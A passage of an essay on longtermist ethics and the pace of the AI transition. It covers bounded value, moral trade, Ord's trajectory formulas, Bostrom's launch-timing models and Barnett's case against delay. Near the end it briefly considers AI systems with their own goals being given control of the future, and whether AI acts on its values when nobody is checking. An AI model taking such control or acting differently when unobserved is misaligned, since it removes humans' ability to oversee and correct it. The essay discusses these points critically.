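Another problem is that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe may have no practical effect. There may be a great many alien civilisations, so that humanity adds only a small amount, d, to a huge existing total, S. Over such a small range, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line:

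f(S + d) − f(S) ≈ f′(S)d.

Doubling what humanity achieves would therefore double its contribution, just as it would without a ceiling. The view also implies that the happiness of ancient or alien societies affects which actions are best today, which seems absurd.

Someone could instead set a ceiling only on the difference that humanity makes, but would then have to decide how to count suffering. Suppose a future contains ten units of good and one of bad. Subtracting the bad before applying tanh gives a value of tanh 9, or almost exactly 1. Applying tanh to each separately gives tanh 10 − tanh 1, or about 0.24, so even a little suffering removes much of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if a happy society around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, a single star system as bad as that society is good would keep a future with 10²² good ones below the halfway mark.

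Subtracting first avoids this result but leads to another odd one. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them would count as no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it near-ideal.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that the value of a future may have an upper limit but has no plausible lower one, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If the upper limit is low, even a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so this view does not support Maxipok. Anyone who held it would have a strong reason to care whether hurried rules allowed owners to torture digital minds.

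### Whether only the best uses of resources count

Dichotomy could also be true for the opposite reason, if hardly any use of resources comes close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. For a hedonist, valorium would be the hedonium in Wei Dai's example. If valorium is thousands of times better than almost anything else people are likely to make, a civilisation that doesn't make it will be nearly worthless compared with one that does.

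The evidence is mixed even for hedonists, and the article remains agnostic. In one preliminary survey, more than half the respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that a few experiences may be far better than the rest. But the perceived strength of light and sound rises roughly with the logarithm of their physical strength, and pleasure may work similarly. The article also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Anyone who prefers the guarantee seems to believe that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best they have known, though they may be unable to imagine it.

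Even if this argument for Dichotomy succeeded, haste would still be unsafe. Most surviving civilisations would be in the low cluster, and a permanent rule that stopped anyone from making valorium would be an existential catastrophe.

The article's best reply is that different groups may divide the universe. The share held by those who want to make valorium might be anything from nothing to everything, and if they hold 30% of the galaxies, the future will have about 30% of its potential value. A hurried division of space that cut their share from 30% to 20% would lose a tenth of all achievable value, even if nothing happened that most people would call a catastrophe. The same reply works against convergence, because some owners might come to hold good values while others never did. The reply is weaker if value has a low ceiling, since a fairly small share might then be enough, provided that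 nobody used the rest to cause suffering.

### How one mistake could lose most of the value

Even if Dichotomy is false, the typical future without extinction could be good or poor. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it probably falls far short of what is possible. They define the best feasible future as one so good that only one in 10,000 would be better. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly great" future has more than half.

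Many moral views imply that a single feature of today's world is enough to make it a moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, and advocates of animal welfare to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms. Cosmopolitans, who care equally about people everywhere, point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. These views can't all be right, but if any of them is, most people hardly notice an enormous wrong that they are living with.

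A common-sense utopia could contain an equally large wrong. Rules written in haste might treat digital minds as property. Even if these minds never suffered, they might be much worse off than they could have been, and they might far outnumber everyone else. Switching one off might be as bad as killing a person. But if digital minds could vote, they might gain control of the government, which would be a disaster if something about specifically human values matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there is often no safe option that would satisfy most reasonable moral views.

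Decisions about population raise similar difficulties. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, a future with a small population of very happy people could have only a tiny fraction of the possible value. Critical-level views count only well-being above a certain threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. On such a view, a galaxy of happy but very short-lived minds could be worse than an empty one. People in either future might be content, so they would have no obvious reason to change it.

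MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the overall value low even if the others score high. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. If there are N independent factors and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors this is about 0.03, which is about 6.5% of the value of the best future in a thousand (about 0.48).

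This pessimism depends on assuming that societies do no better than chance on each factor. If each score were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the expected product of all five would be 0.59. The model illustrates how a single mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely people are to make one. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, a rule that ruined one of the five would remove at most a fifth of the total.

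### Trade between moral views

People with different values may not need to agree if they can bargain. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the minority the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such moral trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future, provided some people with power have good values.

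Trade could also correct parts of a bad settlement. If most owners of digital minds care little about the minds' welfare but could improve it cheaply, the few people who do care could pay the owners to do so. Two groups might also agree to use the same resources in a way that suits both. For example, a group that values pleasure and one that values wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

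Trade works less well between people who want as much as possible of different things from the same galaxies. Two religions that each want every star for the worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Very rich people may increasingly have such unlimited desires, so a minority with good values could face many competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has suitable altruistic values, such people would make up about 1% of those with unlimited desires.

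Threats could do more damage, because a group that does not care about suffering could threaten to create it unless others hand over resources. Suppose groups that carry out such threats use 1% of all resources to produce the worst possible results, and everyone else uses the other 99% perfectly. If good and bad count equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bad counts 100 times as much as good, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the future is worse than nothing. Preventing this would require laws against extortion that every side could accept, and nobody has yet shown how to write them.

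Haste could reduce the gains from trade. If a small group seizes power, good values are less likely to be represented in the bargaining. A majority could also rush to ban something it considers unnatural but a minority values above everything else. These are reasons to protect later bargaining even if the first division of resources is imperfect.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill expected a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is a judgement that depends mostly on how value is measured.

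### Total, bounded and person-affecting views

On the total view, surviving futures could differ in value by many orders of magnitude. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value that was possible. Rules that left distant galaxies empty, or gave them to people who wasted them, would be almost as bad as extinction. On a bounded view that subtracts bad from good and then applies a low ceiling to the result, most peaceful and prosperous futures would be nearly equal in value, and haste would lose little value unless it led to a great deal of suffering.

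For someone unsure which of these views is right, the expected value of a future depends on how they compare the views. Suppose they give equal weight to one unbounded view and two bounded ones, and that a common-sense utopia has 0.01% of the best feasible value on the unbounded view and 80% on each bounded one. The average is about 53%, so settling permanently for that utopia would lose nearly half of the possible value. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that, on this assumption, the discovery in the 1920s that the universe is vastly larger than people had thought should have made the unbounded view almost irrelevant to everyday choices. Other ways of comparing the views give more weight to the unbounded one, and so make a poor settlement look worse.

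On a person-affecting view, the value of the future depends much less on its size. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, Lukas Gloor said that a common-sense utopia would do well on this view because it lets people now alive go on living, and many of them do not have ambitions that need a galaxy. A strict version of the view also faces the non-identity problem. Almost any major decision today changes who will later be born, so people living under bad rules in a million years could not complain that better rules would have helped them, because with better rules they would never have existed. Poor values would then mainly harm people alive when the rules were made. If AI ended ageing, however, those people might live under the rules for a very long time.

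Other versions reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, argued in the same discussion for improving people's lives rather than creating more happy people. Extinction would kill billions, but if humanity survives, it could have an astronomical number of descendants, so he thought it better to focus on how well they will live. When MacAskill raised the non-identity problem, St Jules pointed to views on which it is better to create a person with a good life than a different person with a worse one, even though creating neither would be no worse. On these views, permanently fixing poor values could matter more than extinction.

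Such views assume that adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, argued against this assumption. He compared four outcomes, in which numbers stand for each person's well-being and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
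| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems clearly better than A, since it avoids a miserable life and adds two decent ones. B and C are equally good, because they contain the same number of people with the same levels of well-being. C and D contain the same people and the same total well-being, so on a utilitarian comparison D is no worse than C. So if B is better than A, D must also be better than A. But D differs from A only by adding a happy person, which was supposed to make no difference. Gloor responded by giving up the idea of a single ranking that applies whether or not the people already exist.

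### For someone who rejects moral realism

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not require moral realism, though they often write as though there were one correct moral view. Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts can read "correct" as "what I would want after reflecting in the way I think best", and still fear that the future will fall far short of that standard.

Moral realism makes it more likely that people will eventually hold the same moral views, but they might not act on those views if the truth seems strange or demands great sacrifices. Without realism, there is less reason to expect agreement. Two people could both become hedonistic utilitarians after long reflection and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best. If only a few of those experiences come close to the best by each person's standard, one person's ideal future could be nearly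 worthless to the other.

An anti-realist can also be easy to please. Someone who wants only a good life for their family and friends, in a world without terrible suffering, may consider a great many futures almost ideal. For this person, a rushed transition that ended in peace and plenty would have lost very little value.

For an anti-realist with larger ambitions, the value of a slower transition depends on whether reflection would bring other people's ideals closer to their own. If it would not, extra years of public debate might do little for them, and the most important factor would be who holds power when the rules become permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is better to act mainly on the assumption that many people, and perhaps aliens and AI systems, would converge after enough reflection. They think this partly because the future has much more value if the assumption is true,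 so efforts to improve it can achieve more than one person could by seeking power.

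## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of a worse future

A slower transition would postpone the benefits that advanced AI might bring, from new medicines to the first settlements around other stars. Anyone who recommends slowing down has to show that better values and institutions would be worth the wait.

### Delays and lasting changes on Ord's curve

Ord measures both losses as areas under the same curve. Let v(t) be the value humanity achieves per year, t years from now. Write v₀ for its level today, vₑ for its level at the end, v̄ for the average, and T for the number of years humanity has left. The total value of the future is

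V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = v̄T.

Ord defines four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement brings every later stage forward by the same number of years. A speed-up makes everything happen faster by a constant factor, so the lead over the old path keeps growing. A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every year, and an enhancement multiplies every year's value by a fixed factor. The formulas for advancements and for speed-ups with a fixed end date are approximate and work best for small changes.

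| Change | New curve | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δ years | v(t + δ) | (vₑ − v₀)δ | −v₀δ |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | v(γt) | (vₑ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)T | −v̄(1 − 1/γ)T |
| Gain of size g | v(t) + g | gT | not applicable |
| Enhancement by a factor λ | λv(t) | (λ − 1)v̄T | not applicable |

A delay is an advancement with a negative δ. Permanently worse values are an enhancement with λ below 1, which Ord calls a diminution.

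The value of an advancement does not depend on T, the length of the future. Suppose humanity achieves 1 unit of value a year today and will achieve 100 a year for a million years after the transition. If the end date is fixed, a ten-year delay loses (100 − 1) × 10, or 990 units. Rules that make every year after the transition 0.1% worse reduce the total by 100,000 units. If humanity lasts a billion years instead, the loss from the delay is still 990 units, but the loss from the rules rises to 100 million.

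A pause in AI development might also leave research permanently slower, the reverse of a speed-up. The loss would still be small if civilisation spends nearly all its time on a high plateau, because vₑ and v̄ would be almost equal and slower research would only postpone the plateau. This is true even though the formula for speed-ups contains T, which makes the loss look much worse.

Ord warns that many supposed enhancements might have happened later anyway, like the light bulb in Beckstead's example. He thinks the best candidates for real enhancements are improvements to values before they are locked in. Weighing delay against a worse future therefore depends on the claim that AGI can make values permanent.

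Whether poor values do more harm than a delay depends on how bad they are and how long they last. If each year after the transition has the same value, a ten-year delay loses ten years' worth of that value. Rules that make life 5% worse do the same damage in 200 years, and rules that make it 0.1% worse take 10,000 years. Someone who expects most mistakes to be corrected within a century or two can reasonably think that delay is the bigger loss, unless the mistakes are severe.

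The framework also assumes that value adds up across periods, so it does not fit views that cap the total value of all history. It leaves out any rights or rules that matter for reasons other than value.

### Whether delay would postpone humanity's end

Whether delay is harmful or beneficial depends on what eventually ends human civilisation. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) distinguishes endings whose date depends on human progress from those whose date does not, such as the Sun burning out or an asteroid strike. If the date is fixed and progress comes a year early, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level, which may be far better.

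Other endings would come sooner if progress came sooner. A civilisation might use up its resources, decay under accumulated bureaucracy, or invent a weapon that destroys it. If everything happens a year early, including the end, humanity loses a year at today's level and gains nothing. A ten-year delay would then add ten years at today's level, which in the example above is a gain of 10 units instead of a loss of 990.

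Forethought does not judge which kind of ending is more likely. It points out that historians' evidence cannot settle the matter, because it shows that progress has, on average, made life much better, but not whether progress has also brought the end closer. New technology might lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but these pose little risk of extinction, and progress appears to be creating larger risks of its own.

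The case for a slower AI transition holds even if delay shortens the future. The calculations below assume that settlers spread among the stars and survive until the stars burn out. The end date is then roughly fixed, so a later start leaves them less time.

Ord's simple formulas also assume that delay affects everything equally. But a slower AI transition might hold back technology without slowing moral and political debate, and the hoped-for benefit of delay comes from that difference. The formulas do not cover such uneven changes, which alter the shape of the curve. They give only what is lost by waiting, so the benefit has to be assessed separately.

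### What ten years would cost

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many possible lives would be lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. On those figures, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that computers could support minds, he also supposed that ten billion biological humans could live around each star. Every second of delay would then lose over ten trillion possible lives.

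Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed because any realistic delay is very short compared with the life of a galaxy. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A one-year delay would therefore reduce the future's value by less than a billionth.

Bostrom compared delay with the chance of survival, but the comparison also applies to values. In Ord's model, an action that raises the probability of survival by 1% of its current level adds as much expected value as one that makes every future year 1% better.

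*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes the term "grand challenges" for events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If a ten-year delay made the future 0.1% better, the gain would be over 100,000 times the loss from waiting.

Nobody can be sure that a delay would help. Suppose it has a 51% chance of making the future 0.1% better and a 49% chance of making it 0.1% worse. The expected improvement is

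(0.51 − 0.49) × 0.1% = 0.002%,

which is still over 2,000 times the cost of waiting. For the cost to tip the balance, the chance that delay helps would have to be between 50% and about 50.0005%. Above that range delay is worthwhile, and below it delay would be a mistake even if it cost nothing. On these assumptions, the dispute is almost entirely about whether a slower transition would make the future better or worse.

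The choice is still not easy, because someone might find estimates of 45% and 55% equally reasonable, and then the calculation gives no clear answer. Thorstad's worry that an action's good and bad effects might nearly cancel out applies here, although they would have to cancel almost perfectly before ten lost years mattered.

The result also depends on the future being very long. The table assumes that value stays constant after the transition, at a level far above today's, and that the date the future ends is fixed.

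| How long civilisation lasts | Value lost in a ten-year delay | A certain 0.1% improvement, as a multiple of that loss | The same with 51% to 49% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1 million years | 0.001% | 100 | 2 |
| 1 billion years | 0.000001% | 100,000 | 2,000 |

A slightly better future would barely justify a ten-year wait if civilisation lasts a million years, and would fall far short of justifying it if civilisation lasts only 10,000 years.

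The shape of the curve usually makes less difference. Ord suggests that value might grow with the cube of time as settlers spread out in every direction. The final year would then be worth four times the average, so a delay would lose four times as much value as it would if every year were worth the same. This would cut the 2,000 in the table to 500.

The case for acceleration is stronger if value grows exponentially for as long as civilisation lasts. A delay would then make every later year worse by the same proportion, just as bad rules would. With growth of 2% a year, a ten-year delay would reduce the future's value by about 18%. Ord reasonably doubts that value could grow like this for very long. After 10,000 years of 2% growth, each year would be about 10⁸⁶ times as valuable as a year now, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

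Delay also looks worse if later benefits count for less. Economists often discount money this way, partly because people can invest money they receive early and partly because future generations will probably be richer. Ord accepts these reasons but says they do not apply to value itself. He also cites evidence that people choosing benefits for others, including future generations, are roughly indifferent to when the benefits arrive. If each year did count for 1% less than the one before, the whole future would be worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years. A ten-year delay would then lose nearly a tenth of that value, far more than a 0.1% improvement could make up.

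### Including the chance of survival

A delay might also change the probability of an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this effect "existential impact" and counts it separately from "trajectory impact", the effect on value given survival. In the paper's example, a strong world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but also makes civilisation 5% worse, so it does more harm than good. It would be worth having only if that loss were less than 1%.

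A longer AI transition could present a similar choice, since people would spend more years exposed to dangers that advanced AI might have reduced. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with a fast transition and 89.9% with a slow one, and the slow one makes a surviving civilisation 0.1% better. If a surviving civilisation is worth 1 after a fast transition, slowing down changes the expected value by (0.899 − 0.9) × 1 + 0.899 × 0.001, or about −0.0001, so the extra risk slightly outweighs the improvement. The ten years lost to the slow transition are negligible compared with either effect.

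The same calculation can favour delay. Extra years might allow more work on AI safety, and if this raised the probability of survival, both kinds of impact would be positive. The argument about haste does not rely on this benefit, because it assumes that AI obeys people and nobody dies, but a real decision about AI policy would have to include it.

### Deaths and illness among people now alive

Accelerationists are usually more concerned about the people who would die during a delay than about unused stars. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 620 million over ten years, most of them from diseases of old age and other medical problems. Advanced AI could not prevent all of these deaths, and clinical trials would slow some treatments. But if it could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, a ten-year delay might deprive hundreds of millions of people of many years of healthy life.

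The calculations above include these deaths but give them almost no weight. On Bostrom's lower figure of ten trillion lives lost per second, 620 million deaths matter less than a delay of one ten-thousandth of a second in settling space. Some readers will conclude that a way of counting that treats so many deaths as negligible is flawed.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compared developing it to risky surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying during it but will die of the disease it was meant to treat.

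His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

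which means that x can be as high as 97%. If AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The model can also allow for a better quality of life after the launch, which raises both limits.

The 97% limit follows from adding up years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk could also mean the expected share of the population killed. On that reading, the model would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Many people who care about everyone now alive would find this monstrous.

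The model also applies the average gain to everyone. If only one survivor in ten received the life-extending treatment and the others kept their 40 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in 100 received it, that risk would fall to 25%. A rushed transition that left a small group in control of the technology might therefore offer most living people much less than the average gain.

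### How long Bostrom's models recommend waiting

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year as safety research advances. Let r be the continuous rate of this fall, m₀ the annual death rate before AGI (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

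or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these waits:

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

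Waiting is pointless if safety improves too slowly to help, and a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly. People in the model wait longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate, but even then they launch before AI is safe. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch after 9.4 years, with a 19% chance that everyone dies.

Further models change the length of the wait but not the general result. If people care less about years far in the future, the prospect of living for centuries is worth somewhat less to them, so a longer wait makes sense. But if life after AGI would be much better than life now, the same impatience makes them want it sooner. People who would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or ended their lives should also wait somewhat longer.

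Bostrom sums up a more detailed version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He separates the years before AGI becomes possible from any pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can study the real system and get its help. In this version, the best pause often lasts a few months or years, and in many scenarios it is also best to reach the point where AGI is possible sooner than people otherwise would.

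He also considers a policy of launching fairly soon if the system keeps passing safety tests and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance, if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than others, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date for society as a whole is earlier still. Bostrom also argues that old age seems less valuable mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. This is his reply to the objection that people who reach 70 have already had a full life and gain little from further years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining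 year in exchange for excellent health.

If better medicine were about to cut death rates sharply without AGI, people could accept a much longer wait for AGI. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A treatment for ageing that arrived before AGI would remove much of the conflict between saving living people and taking time over permanent decisions.

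### Objections to the paper, and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom set aside what he called "arcane" considerations, including aliens, infinite ethics and digital minds with moral status. He also left out the interests of people whose existence depends on what we do. These exclusions remove from his analysis most of the harm that a rushed transition might do by fixing poor values. Rules that allowed people to own and mistreat digital minds for a billion years would not affect his results unless they also made life worse for humans now alive.

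In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objected strongly to Bostrom's paper. He cares about future generations, and he thinks an analysis of what people want should count that concern. He said readers will take away a case for rushing, and he accused Bostrom of preparing a convenient defence against anyone who calls it reckless, namely that he was only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish that analysis now and leave the one about future generations for later.

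Haggstrom also complained that the models measure people's welfare and mostly ignore their other preferences. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and that overruling them for their own good would be paternalistic. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he found it shocking that the paper does not discuss consent.

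Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other in his paper. An old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild might want an earlier one to save the grandparent, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This answers part of the complaint about preferences, but it does not cover people who care about descendants not yet born or who want humanity to continue after their own deaths.

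Replying to similar objections from other readers, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress on a complicated question by examining one part at a time. His earlier papers had examined the interests of all possible future people. He had meant to include that perspective in the new paper, but left it out to limit the length. He also argued that governments' priorities are closer to benefiting their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

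Bostrom's defence of the method is reasonable, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they do not hold. But this defence also limits what accelerationists can conclude from the paper. A result that leaves out future people cannot show that the benefits of haste outweigh a harm that falls almost entirely on them. The remark about governments describes how they behave and does not show that they are right. Haggstrom's demand for consent would apply to permanent rules about space or digital minds even if AI posed no danger to anyone's life.

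### How much the person-affecting view changes the answer

Bostrom's model can be adapted to the case where AI is safe but a rushed transition produces worse institutions. Suppose that life under the hurried institutions would be as good as life today, and that ten years' delay would make life after AGI better by a proportion s. With a launch today, people now alive can expect 1,400 years each. If they wait, about 78% of them survive the decade, and the average person lives 8.8 years of it. Waiting is better for them if

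8.8 + 0.78 × 1,400 × (1 + s) > 1,400,

which requires s to be at least 28%. Replacing 1,400 years with a million barely changes this, because what matters is the 22% of people who die before the launch.

On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, the same delay is worthwhile if it improves the future by one hundred-millionth. The two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 30 million. Any realistic benefit from a slower transition is likely to fall between them, so a person's view about future people may determine whether they favor the delay before they look at any evidence about institutions.

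Many people care about both living and future people, and for them the answer depends on how they combine the two concerns. If they simply add up everyone's well-being, the future population is so large that the impersonal threshold still applies. They could instead give the two views equal weight and measure each gain or loss as a share of what is at stake on that view. A ten-year delay alone would take away about 21% of living people's expected years. If better institutions improved life by the same proportion for living and future people, the improvement would have to be about 12% to justify the delay.

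An improvement of 12% is not absurdly large if most surviving civilisations fall as far short of their potential as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect. But the 12% has to be an average that includes the chance of making things worse. Even a delay with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the future and a 49% chance of losing all of it would improve that value by only 2% on average. Someone with this mixed view therefore needs good evidence that a delay would help a lot. They might also prefer a one-year delay, which would need an improvement of a little over 1% to be worthwhile.

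The person-affecting view can also support delay. In 2003 Bostrom argued that everyone should assign at least about a 1% chance to some people then alive surviving to enjoy the resources of other galaxies. Those people would have a personal interest in how the galaxies were divided, and a settlement that left them with nothing might be worse for them than a few years' delay. This gives them a reason to want fair institutions, though they must also survive long enough to benefit.

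### Distrust of tiny probabilities

When the future at stake is very large, very small chances can seem to matter more than anything else. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In a 2016 book, Haggstrom wrote that he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking this literally. A leader who did so might sacrifice a great many people for an almost imperceptible reduction in risk.

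The St Petersburg game shows how multiplying probabilities by values can lead to strange results. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each toss. The average payout is infinite, because ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes keep adding to it, yet no sensible person would pay everything they own to play. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a ceiling on value would avoid this result, since no prize could then be large enough to make up for a sufficiently small chance. Another possible response is to ignore chances below some very low level.

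Neither response clearly defeats the case for a slower transition. Suppose a government can delay AI by ten years, with a 51% chance of making the future 0.1% better and a 49% chance of making it 0.1% worse. If the effect lasts a billion years, the expected benefit is worth 20,000 years of civilisation at its later level, compared with ten years lost to the delay. The delay would still break even if the chance of the effect lasting that long were only one in 2,000, which is higher than the chance of some events people insure their houses against.

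The probabilities are much smaller for individuals. A campaigner might have a one in a million chance of bringing about the delay. These odds reduce the expected benefit and the expected cost equally, so they don't affect whether the delay would be good. They do matter if the campaigner could instead spend the same money on medicine that would almost certainly save several lives. Someone who distrusts tiny chances then has a reason to choose the medicine, but not to campaign for a faster transition.

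A low ceiling on value makes a bigger difference because it would remove most of the expected benefit of waiting, while the deaths of people now alive would be just as bad. Any chance of preventing enormous suffering would still be a reason to wait.

The 51% is the weakest number in the government's calculation. Although it is not a tiny probability, the case for delay depends on a small difference, the two points between the chances of helping and harming. No experiment or historical record can measure the effect of a slower AI transition on values a billion years from now to within two percentage points. A government that waited would be relying on general reasons to think that people make better permanent decisions when they have more time.

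## How slowing down could also fix poor values

People may make better permanent decisions when they have more time. But to slow AI down, governments would need laws, inspectors and penalties, and they would have to decide who stays in control in the meantime. Any of these arrangements could outlast the slowdown.

In 2023 a group of longtermists, forecasters and campaigners debated whether to pause AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about the debate, they all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. They mainly feared that AI might destroy the world, but several objections to a pause apply equally well to the risk of permanently fixing poor values.

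### Keeping today's values in charge

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to develop faster, has argued that delay could entrench the wrong values. Replying to longtermists who want more time to align AI with human interests, he objects that serving those interests is not the same as doing the most good for all beings that can feel or want things. If AI systems would have had better values than ours, a delay that keeps humans in charge would preserve the worse set. Barnett argues that nobody has good evidence that AI values would be worse, though he doesn't claim to know that they would be better. Without such evidence, he thinks neither delay nor speed should be the default.

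He also gives a reason to expect AI to have decent values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he writes that developers will probably train AI systems on human data, so the systems will largely share our social and moral concepts. He expects them to be conscious too. He would therefore be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values.

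Barnett is discussing AI systems with goals of their own, whereas the argument about haste assumes obedient ones. His objection still partly applies to obedient AI, because reliable obedience would let a ruler enforce a constitution for a billion years. If a slower transition gives engineers time to make AI more obedient, it also gives rulers a better tool for entrenching whatever they already believe. Twenty careful years spent on keeping AI under control could still produce a rule that digital minds are property, as could three hurried years.

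However, an AI could share our moral concepts without caring about them, just as a confidence trickster understands honesty without valuing it. Even an AI that did absorb its values from human writing would absorb them from a society that runs factory farms, so it is unclear why its values would be much better than ours. The best reply is that ignorance about AI values is a reason to study them before giving AI systems power that nobody could take back. A delay would allow time for that, as long as people did not also use it to write permanent human control into law.

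Researchers could support Barnett's objection by showing that AI systems reach better moral conclusions than people do, and act on them when nobody is checking. They would also have to show that a delay makes human control harder to give up later. Even then, the objection would apply only to slowing AI in order to keep humans in charge permanently, not to a delay that left the status of digital minds open.

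### The knife's edge

Barnett also complains that the case for delay depends on a small margin of probability, where a 51% chance that delay helps is enough to justify a pause. He says that people who reasoned like this in other areas would keep changing course based on fragile analysis.

The complaint is partly mistaken. Someone who must choose once between two options, with equal amounts to gain or lose, should choose the one more likely to be right, however small the margin. If slowing down has a 51% chance of being right, it is still a better choice than going faster, which has a 49% chance.

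The complaint is more persuasive as a doubt about the 51% itself. Since that figure rests only on general arguments, one more good argument could move it to 47%. Governments might need years to negotiate a pause, so they could not keep up with such changes. This is a reason to avoid expensive commitments that are hard to undo, whether to a pause or to a race.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, proposes relying on effects that people can predict. He observes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, despite plenty of data, and he thinks nobody can credibly forecast the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. He would therefore judge delay mainly by what it does to people now alive, who would wait longer for better medicine and greater wealth. He says anyone who appeals to the far future must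 show that delay would put civilisation on a better path and that the improvement would last.

If the effects of delay wash out, though, delay cannot entrench human values either. These two worries are alternatives, so a critic of delay cannot add them together.

In response to Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett could not claim ignorance of AI's harms while treating its benefits as guaranteed. He added that even if AI invented new drugs instantly, approval would take at least about seven years. The near-term benefits are still easier to forecast than the state of the galaxy, but they are less certain than the housing comparison implies.

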